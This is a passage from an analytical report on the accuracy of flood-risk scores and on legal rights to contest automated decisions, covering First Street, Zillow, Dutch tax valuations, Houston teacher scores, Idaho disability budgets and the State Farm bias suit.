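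Hilgers also points out that First Street calculates scores even where it lacks important data on elevation or drainage, and leaves out what owners have done to protect their homes. First Street admits both limits in some of its material, but not on the property pages that buyers see.

Some of First Street's pages for Nebraska towns contained obvious mistakes. One listed coastal flooding as a risk in South Sioux City, about 1,000 miles from the sea. Another, for McCook, reported that 34 out of 32 facilities were at risk from wildfire. The company later corrected the figure to 18. These mistakes show careless checking, but they are weak evidence about the accuracy of any particular house's flood score.

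One of Hilgers's allegations contains a logical error. An Omaha home had a flood score of 6 and a 74 per cent chance of flooding within 30 years. According to First Street's guide, homes with at least a 99 per cent chance score 6 or higher. Hilgers reverses this rule and concludes that a score of 6 implies at least a 99 per cent chance. Under the guide, a home with a lower chance could also score 6, perhaps because the water would be deeper.

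The evidence of harm to sellers is also incomplete. The property website Zillow found that 52 per cent of high-flood-risk homes listed in June 2024 had sold by March 2025, compared with 71 per cent of low-risk homes. But it found a gap in every year back to 2018, before First Street's scores appeared on listings. Some buyers avoid a house beside a river whether or not they see a score. A better study would follow homes whose scores changed while the flood risk did not. One owner quoted in the complaint reported that their score rose from 1 to 8 within about a year, with no change to the property that would explain it.

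Nebraska wants a permanent injunction against the deceptive practices, a civil penalty for each violation, refunds and its legal costs. First Street might be able to comply with an injunction by dropping the term "peer-reviewed" and adding a warning, without changing any score. The refunds would cover money First Street obtained through the violations, such as subscription fees. They would not compensate a seller who accepted $20,000 less for a house, because the buyer kept that money.

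MSCI, a financial data company that recently bought First Street, did not respond to a request for comment on the Florida suit. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told reporters that First Street's marketing was a concern but that such lawsuits could discourage companies from providing climate-risk data at all. She said scientific models "can disagree without being willfully deceptive". Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

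### Zillow's removal of the scores

Zillow began showing First Street's scores in late 2024 and stopped in November 2025. Brown (2025), in *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*, reports that the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a property database funded by brokers and agents, had questioned the accuracy of the flood models. Estate agents complained that the scores hurt sales, and some owners found they had no way to challenge them.

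A couple in Chappaqua, New York, sued for $500,000, claiming that a flood score had "stigmatized" their home. Their complaint cited a dammed stream and the town's measures against heavy rain, according to RISMedia's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores* (2025). Zillow responded in a court filing that the scores were forecasts and "not a statement of verifiable fact". If that is right, the couple will struggle to prove that the score was a false statement. But Zillow's argument is hard to reconcile with First Street's description of its scores as accurate at the property level.

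Zillow dropped First Street's climate risk scores after complaints from agents, who earn their commission when homes sell and whose databases Zillow depends on for its listings. The decision was not a scientific judgment of the model. Realtor.com, Redfin and Homes.com kept the scores, according to *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales*. Zillow still links to First Street's website, where buyers can find the ratings.

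First Street says that "as a rule" it does not change scores in response to individual disputes. An owner can buy a full report and enter better details about the house to get a more accurate estimate, but the public score stays the same.

The Nebraska Attorney General describes a few exceptions. First Street agreed to remove one home from its website after the owner complained to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, that the map showed a ditch running through the house. In New Hampshire, a home's rating fell from 9 to 7 after The Wall Street Journal asked why the linked report gave a different address. A home in Asheville, North Carolina, had a rating of 10 but stayed dry during Hurricane Helene. After local news coverage, First Street removed the rating and told the owners it had "reduced confidence" in its flood results for the area.

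There is a case for refusing most requests to change scores, because sellers would mostly dispute high ones, as with appeals against flood maps, and the corrections could make the scores understate risk overall. But this does not justify leaving input errors uncorrected, such as a wrong address or a ditch that does not exist. First Street could accept documents that prove such errors and still refuse to negotiate over the model's results.

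Removing the scores helped sellers with accurate high risk ratings as much as those with wrong ones, because it hid valid warnings from buyers along with false alarms.

### How often the models agree

Several researchers have compared First Street's estimates with those of other models. Nebraska's complaint cites the studies that support its case, so the cited studies are not a neutral sample.

Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared First Street's flood data with a second, urban flood model and found a 24 per cent chance that the two would agree on which properties were at risk. The models' estimates of the population exposed to flooding differed by a factor of four to seven within individual municipalities. Claims Journal reports that Bloomberg also compared First Street's 2020 estimates for Los Angeles with an academic team's and found that the two sets overlapped about a quarter of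 the time.

A figure like 24 per cent needs care. Suppose two models each put 800 of a city's 10,000 homes at high risk:

| | High risk in model B | Not high risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk in model A | 310 | 490 |
| Not high risk in model A | 490 | 8,710 |

Of the 1,290 homes that at least one model rates as high risk, 310 (24 per cent) get that rating from both. The models give the same answer for 9,020 homes, or 90 per cent of the city, but most of these are homes that neither model rates as high risk. An owner with a high rating from model A would learn more from the share of model A's 800 high-risk homes that model B also rates as high risk, which is 310 homes, or 39 per cent.

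Schubert and colleagues attributed the errors partly to steep ground and to assumptions about flood defences. National models also lack good data on city drains. First Street converts a terrain model from 30-metre to 3-metre resolution, which is still too coarse to show a kerb or low garden wall that diverts shallow water.

In October 2025 the Climate Financial Risk Forum, a British group convened by financial regulators, published a comparison of 13 companies' models, including First Street's. Some models showed high flood exposure for a property when others showed none. The results differed more for forecasts further into the future, and a small change in a property's recorded location could alter the result.

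In 2024, CarbonPlan, a non-profit that evaluates climate data, asked nine companies for a small sample of their estimates. It found only modest agreement among those that supplied data. First Street referred CarbonPlan to a website whose terms appeared to prohibit the intended reuse.

### When disagreement counts against a model

Two models can give different figures for the same house and both be right. Suppose a house has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of flooding from the river and a 0.9 per cent chance of flooding from heavy rain. A model that covers only river flooding would give 0.1 per cent a year, while one that covers both and reports the chance of at least one flood in 30 years would give about 26 per cent.

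This explains part of the gap between First Street and the official flood maps. First Street counts more than twice as many properties at risk from a 1-in-100-year flood as the government, and says the difference arises largely along small streams. In South Sioux City, it rates 1,461 properties at major or higher flood risk, while FEMA puts 91 in its high-risk zone. The two counts use different definitions of risk, though Hilgers presents the contrast as evidence of exaggeration.

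If two models estimate the yearly chance of the same event at 1 and 10 per cent, at least one is wrong. The disagreement does not show which, and averaging them could make a good estimate worse. A third model that agrees with the first supports the first estimate only if the two models do not share terrain data or assumptions.

Comparing models with actual losses can resolve more than comparing them with each other. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) compared seven flood models with claims paid by the federal flood insurance programme. According to the Nebraska Attorney General, models from Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's came within 4 per cent of past losses, while First Street's damage estimates were about twice those losses. First Street also predicted 1.38 times as many flooded properties as the claims records showed, even though insured homes are concentrated in dangerous areas and should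 flood more often than the homes First Street examined.

This is the strongest scientific evidence against First Street, though it has limits. Modelling companies often adjust their models to match past claims. If the three successful companies used these claims, the comparison partly tests their models on the same data used to build them. Past claims may also underestimate future flooding if rainfall is increasing.

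First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, rejected the criticism by Schubert and colleagues, arguing that the best test of a model is real flooding, including federal damage claims. That standard is sensible, but First Street did badly when Dusseau and colleagues later applied it. First Street advertises its methods as "proven against real environmental events", but acknowledges elsewhere that its recreations of past floods leave out heavy rain, which the state of Nebraska says causes most flooding there.

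Climate Impact Lab, a research group, calls First Street's flood data the de facto standard in academic studies of how flood risk affects property values and insurance. But a study that uses the data to explain house prices does not test how well the data predicts which houses flood.

### Testing a probability for one house

Owners whose homes have never flooded often take this as proof that a high score is wrong. The strength of that argument depends on the annual probability of flooding and the number of years without a flood. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 74 per cent chance (0.99^30) of staying dry for 30 years, and a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that one year's weather does not affect the next.

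| Yearly chance of flooding | Dry for 10 years | Dry for 30 years | Dry for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 36% | 1% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

Thirty dry years would therefore be unsurprising if the yearly chance of a flood were 1 per cent, but surprising if it were 10 per cent. If two models gave the house those two figures, the dry record would support the lower one, because thirty dry years are about 17 times as likely at 1 per cent (a 74 per cent chance) as at 10 per cent (a 4.2 per cent chance).

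The 36 per cent row comes from a homeowner's complaint that First Street gave a 113-year-old house, which had never flooded, an 89 per cent chance of at least three feet of water within five years, or about 36 per cent a year. At that rate, the house would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of staying dry for the past ten years. The estimate was almost certainly wrong unless something nearby had recently changed, such as a drain or an embankment.

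First Street replies to such complaints that climate change can put a home at risk even if it has never flooded. That is a reasonable explanation when a model projects that the yearly chance of flooding will rise from 1 to 2 per cent over several decades, but it poorly supports an 89 per cent chance in the next five years, because warming would have had to increase the risk enormously in a very short time.

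Art Carter, chief executive of the California listing service, made a similar objection. He said that whole neighbourhoods were shown as having a 50 per cent chance of flooding that year and a 99 per cent chance within five years, although some had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. A dry record that long is strong evidence against such high probabilities.

Testing low probabilities requires many houses. If a model gives each of 10,000 homes a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, about 2,000 should flood over 20 years, counting a home each time it floods. A total of 500 would be strong evidence that the model's estimates are too high, provided the homes were spread over many river basins. Ten thousand homes in one valley would be a much poorer test, since a single storm could flood most of them or none.

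A model that predicts the right total number of floods may still be wrong about individual homes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 homes stand in hollows and each have a 10 per cent chance of flooding each year, while the other 9,000 stand on high ground and have no chance of flooding. A model that gives every home a 1 per cent chance correctly predicts an average of 100 floods a year but is wrong about every home. Counting floods separately for hollows and high ground would expose the mistake.

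The owner of one house can also check the steps that produced its score. A survey may show that the model uses the wrong height for the ground or the floor. Engineers could also simulate a past storm, as FEMA could for Louisiana's levees. If a simulation of Hurricane Helene showed water inside the Asheville house, which stayed dry in the actual storm, they would have found an error in how the model treats that site. If the simulation also showed the house staying dry, Helene would not be evidence against the score, and the engineers would have to examine the other storms that produced the high rating.

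## What general law on automated decisions requires

The owner of a house with a doubtful flood rating can have the ground surveyed, but cannot rerun the model unless the company allows it. In disputes over Dutch property tax, teachers' jobs and disability care, courts have considered whether people have a right to check a decision produced by a computer. The argument for such a right is that being allowed to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find the mistake in it, and the mistake may be in data, assumptions or calculations that only the other side can see.

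The courts in these cases largely accepted that argument, but they differed over how much the person must be able to see and what should happen when the government cannot show it.

### A Dutch owner's request for the land scale

Dutch municipalities use computer models to value homes each year for tax. The owner of a parsonage thought its valuation was too high and asked for the land scale, which shows how the municipality calculates a lot's value from its size. The municipality did not provide the scale until the case reached the appeal court. The Montana formula for the Anglands' lot is a similar scale.

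According to *Van black box naar glass box* (Kastelein 2023), the appeal court held that the owner needed the scale to check the land values of both the parsonage and the homes the municipality had compared it with. When the municipality cited practical difficulties, the judges answered that it had to organise its records so that it could retrieve the components of a valuation.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on August 17, 2018 that when an authority bases a decision wholly or partly on an automated process, it must make the choices, data and assumptions behind the decision open to inspection and verification if the person affected wants to check it. Otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing. The duty applies even if the authority has not yet put the information into a document, according to the judgment, which de Bont (2020) quotes at length in *Het procesdossier*.

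The duty does not normally cover the software. Three months earlier, the same court had ruled that relevant data in a database count as case documents but that a program in principle does not. A Dutch owner can therefore demand the land scale, the sales and the adjustments without a dispute over source code.

The parsonage's owner won legal costs but not a lower value, because the municipality had used comparable sales to show that its valuation was not too high. Several later cases ended the same way. In October 2020, for example, a court found that a municipality should have disclosed the land scale and its ratings for features such as quality and maintenance, but did not change the value.

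A case from Castricum shows how weak the duty can be in practice. The owner asked how the model had arrived at €320,000, and the town could not answer, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value*. In February 2020 the Amsterdam appeal court held that the town did not have to supply data it could not access, and let the decision stand. Kastelein rightly considers this hard to reconcile with the 2018 ruling. If a town can escape the duty by not understanding its own model, towns with little control over their suppliers have to explain less.

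Awarding costs gives municipalities a reason to disclose, but it also attracts no-win, no-fee agents, who can profit from a missing document even when the valuation is sound. These agents handled about half of the 205,000 homes under objection in 2022, up from 36 per cent of 160,000 in 2019.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a model owned by SAS, a software company. The model compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the statewide average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. With a standard error of 2, a teacher whose result was –4.02 got –2.01, which meant "well below" expected growth, while a teacher whose result was –3.98 got –1.99, which meant "below".

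The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, as Education Week (2017) reported. They argued that the district was denying them due process because nobody outside SAS could verify a score.

The evidence in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) was damaging to the school district. SAS withheld the program from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with much more access than a teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate just one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

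Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. The controllers had been entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith held that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. The district objected that it could not force SAS to reveal trade secrets. Smith accepted this but reasoned that the proper remedy was to stop using the secret scores for employment decisions.

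Smith treated accuracy as two separate questions, whether SAS calculated the score correctly from the right data and whether the score measures good teaching. The teachers' claim on the first question survived, but their claim on the second failed because a government policy only has to be rational, and the Constitution allows "blunt tools". Their own expert had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. In the terms used for property models, the Constitution helped the teachers look for input errors and faulty calculations but gave them almost no help against model error.

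Smith had only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, so this was not a final judgment. The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

### Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, the challengers won a ruling against the model itself. The state sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community. An assessor records the person's needs, and a program called the budget tool calculates the budget from them. For one woman, the tool started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

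Idaho changed the tool's weights in July 2011, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower, according to Midpage, a legal research service. A later version of the notices listed factors that might have mattered. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* reports that Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected that version too, because it did not tell people which factors had changed their own budgets.

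The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, revealed how the state had built the tool. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) says the state used only 733 of its 3,512 initial records. It discarded some for errors, such as a budget of $24 million, and the software could not use others because they lacked assessment data. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. They had never checked how many people this affected, and they had not recalculated the tool each year, although they knew they should.

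The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. "But averages do not negate specifics," Winmill wrote. The state made the same mistake as someone who defends the value of house B with the median ratio for the county.

Winmill held in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. He also faulted the appeals process, in which the state barred people from using the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill suggested letting people use the relevant pages under a protective order, which would limit who else could see them.

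An injunction restored the plaintiffs' budgets to the level before July 2011 without waiting for a better tool, whereas the judge in Louisiana's flood insurance case left the new prices in force. But fixing the system has been very slow. The two sides settled in 2016, and the state then considered a new assessment whose publisher also wanted to keep the manual from participants. A judge ruled in 2023 that this secrecy "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the work. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair system.

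The lawsuit caused some of the delay. A state manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice while the case was pending.

### How far these rulings reach property and insurance

The most transferable principle is that a government should let people check the facts and calculations behind a decision about them, even if these include a supplier's trade secrets. This matters especially for property tax in the United States, because the presumption of correctness makes the owner prove the error. Under the Dutch rule, Johnston, the Wyoming homeowner, could have demanded the figures behind the assessor's neighbourhood ratio, though Dutch experience suggests that the valuation might well have stood anyway.

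American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely an error is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The result is different for a tax bill than for a cut in home care. For the imaginary Colorado house, the wrong floor area costs the owner $200 a year, which the owner can get back later. Someone who loses home care may have to move into an institution, and a refund does not undo the move. Winmill also ordered the state to find a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut. That makes sense for people who often cannot read the notice, but it would be hard to justify for homeowners in general.

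A tax valuation is also easier to check independently. Houston's teachers had no independent way to find out whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but a homeowner who cannot see the assessor's model can still hire an appraiser and compare the house with recent sales. Owners have no such check on a wildfire hazard class, so the Houston reasoning fits it better, at least where the class imposes duties on the owner.

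The analogy mostly fails for private insurance, because due process does not bind companies. Smith could tell a school district to give up secret scores, but the same argument would not apply to an insurer that buys a secret model and refuses to renew a policy.

### Rules written for algorithms and AI

Four sets of rules come closest to covering property and insurance models. They differ mainly in whether they give rights to the person affected or impose duties on the company.

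The insurance commissioners' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued it by the end of 2025. In it, regulators remind insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and expect them to keep a written programme for testing and supervising their systems, including those they buy from suppliers. The bulletin is guidance and does not create new rights for customers.

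Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. The state's insurance division writes the detailed rules one type of insurance at a time. By late 2025 it had written rules for life, car and health insurance, but not homeowners' insurance.

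Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gives individuals much more protection. It covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. But an insurer subject to the 2021 law counts as complying with the AI Act, so a homeowner refused cover would probably not get the AI Act's appeal. A county's tax valuation may also fall outside the act, which covers essential government services, because a tax bill is not obviously a service. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time for a rewrite. The table below describes the 2024 text and may not match the current version.

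Federal standards for automated home valuations took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply when a lender, or a firm that packages mortgages for investors, uses a model to value a borrower's main home. The company must have controls designed to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation and conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with discrimination law. The standards do not apply to a county's mass appraisal.

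| Rule | Notice that a model is in use | Reasons | Correction of data | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' model bulletin | Insurers should have a process for it | "Appropriate" information | No individual right | No individual right |
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law and its rules | No general right | Covered insurers need a process for answering complaints clearly | No individual right | No individual right |
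| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision | Yes, for personal data | Yes, on appeal, if technically feasible |
| Federal valuation standards | No | No | No | No |

Separate federal lending rules generally require a lender to give the applicant a copy of any valuation made for a first mortgage on a home, including a report from an automated model. The applicant can then check the report for errors, such as the wrong number of bathrooms, but the valuation standards create no right to have them corrected.

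The commissioners have since focused on oversight by regulators. Bailey, in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, reports that 12 states, including California, Colorado and Florida, joined a 2026 pilot of a tool for examining how insurers manage AI. The association planned to adopt the final version that November. Its earlier survey of health insurers found that nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias. A regulator who asks for those tests could find an error that no customer would notice, but a customer whose claim is late would not benefit directly.

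### Huskey v. State Farm

Older discrimination law may apply more broadly than the AI rules. In December 2022 two Black homeowners in Illinois, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, sued State Farm over how it screened their storm damage claims. They allege that its algorithms flag Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white customers', and they want to represent Black homeowners across the Midwest.

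In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off four attached townhouses in Evanston. Wynn and a white neighbour both filed claims with State Farm on March 6. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, says the complaint alleges that State Farm demanded more documents and inspections from Wynn and took about three months longer to process Wynn's claim. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, but one pair of claims can differ for many reasons, including which employee handled them.

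To show a wider pattern, the plaintiffs rely on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. White customers were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month, and Black customers were 39 per cent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. If 40 per cent of white customers had to submit it, for instance, about 56 per cent of Black customers would have had to. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 16 percentage points in samples of this size, assuming everyone surveyed had made a claim.

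The survey is weaker evidence about the cause. It relies on customers' recollections, and groups may differ in the kind or size of damage they claim for. Respondents could not tell whether an algorithm, an adjuster or a shortage of roofers had caused the delay.

The plaintiffs do not have to prove that State Farm meant to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, which means practices that harm one group more than others without good reason. HUD (2023), the federal housing department, set out a three-step test. The plaintiff must show that a practice causes the unequal effect, and the defendant must then show that it serves a substantial and legitimate interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. Because the Supreme Court based its ruling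 on the statute, a change in the department's rule would not by itself abolish such claims.

State Farm moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs blamed an "unspecified combination" of tools. The objection is partly reasonable, since the first step requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice. But customers can hardly name an insurer's internal software before they have access to its documents.

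In September 2023 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2023) dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023), Judge Virginia Kendall found a plausible link between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, but rejected some claims because the plaintiffs had not shown how discrimination damaged their property. The ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

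In January 2025, a magistrate judge in *Huskey v. State Farm* granted State Farm a protective order and mostly denied the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The parties were still exchanging evidence on February 19, 2026, according to Haska and Younas's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023, since updated).

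If the case continues, the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that one lawsuit can represent everyone. In April 2026 a different appeal court decertified a class action for the owners of 90,000 used vehicles who disputed how another State Farm company had valued their wrecked cars. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reported that the company was entitled to show it had paid individual owners a fair price. Huskey's claim suits a class action better, because disparate impact is by definition a pattern across a group. Her request for compensation suits one less well, because the loss from a delay differs from house to house. The plaintiffs also want an order making State Farm monitor or audit its algorithms, which would not require anyone to calculate each customer's loss.

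### Does human review cure the error?

Lawmakers often offer human review as the remedy for a bad automated decision, and the best evidence for it comes from Idaho. Until the state abolished a procedure called reconsideration, staff could review the budgets its tool produced, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered. These may have been mostly the worst cases, so the rate may not apply to the rest, but staff did find shortfalls the tool had missed.

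The review that replaced it was a review in name only. A program manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which the state had not defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change a budget or approve a rejected service.

Houston's hearing officers could in theory disregard the score. The district argued that they could treat it as one factor among several, but Smith did not believe that they could freely disregard a number the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores, which the district denied. If supervisors did so, their ratings were partly based on the scores, and agreement between the two would not confirm that the scores were accurate.

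A reviewer can find the error in the imaginary house's wildfire score only by comparing the slope the model used with the owner's survey. To help the owner, the reviewer must also have the authority to correct the slope and reverse the refusal to renew. The reviewer needs enough time as well, and must not have to meet a target for upholding decisions.

Even a well-informed reviewer who is free to overrule the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they see but wrongly change 10 per cent of the right ones. Suppose also that if review is optional, 200 people ask for it, 80 of whom received a wrong decision.

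| | Review of all 1,000 | Review of the 200 who ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 60 | 48 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 90 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 130 | 64 |

Reviewing every decision makes the results worse, because the model was right most of the time and reviewers had many correct decisions that they could wrongly change. Reviewing on request works much better here, but only because most people with wrong decisions knew to ask. In Idaho, however, almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

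Reviewers who see one file at a time will also miss systematic error. An employee rechecking Wynn's claim might find a good reason for each extra document State Farm requested. The employee would need the neighbour's file to notice that State Farm had asked the neighbour for fewer documents, and several thousand more files to tell bias from coincidence.
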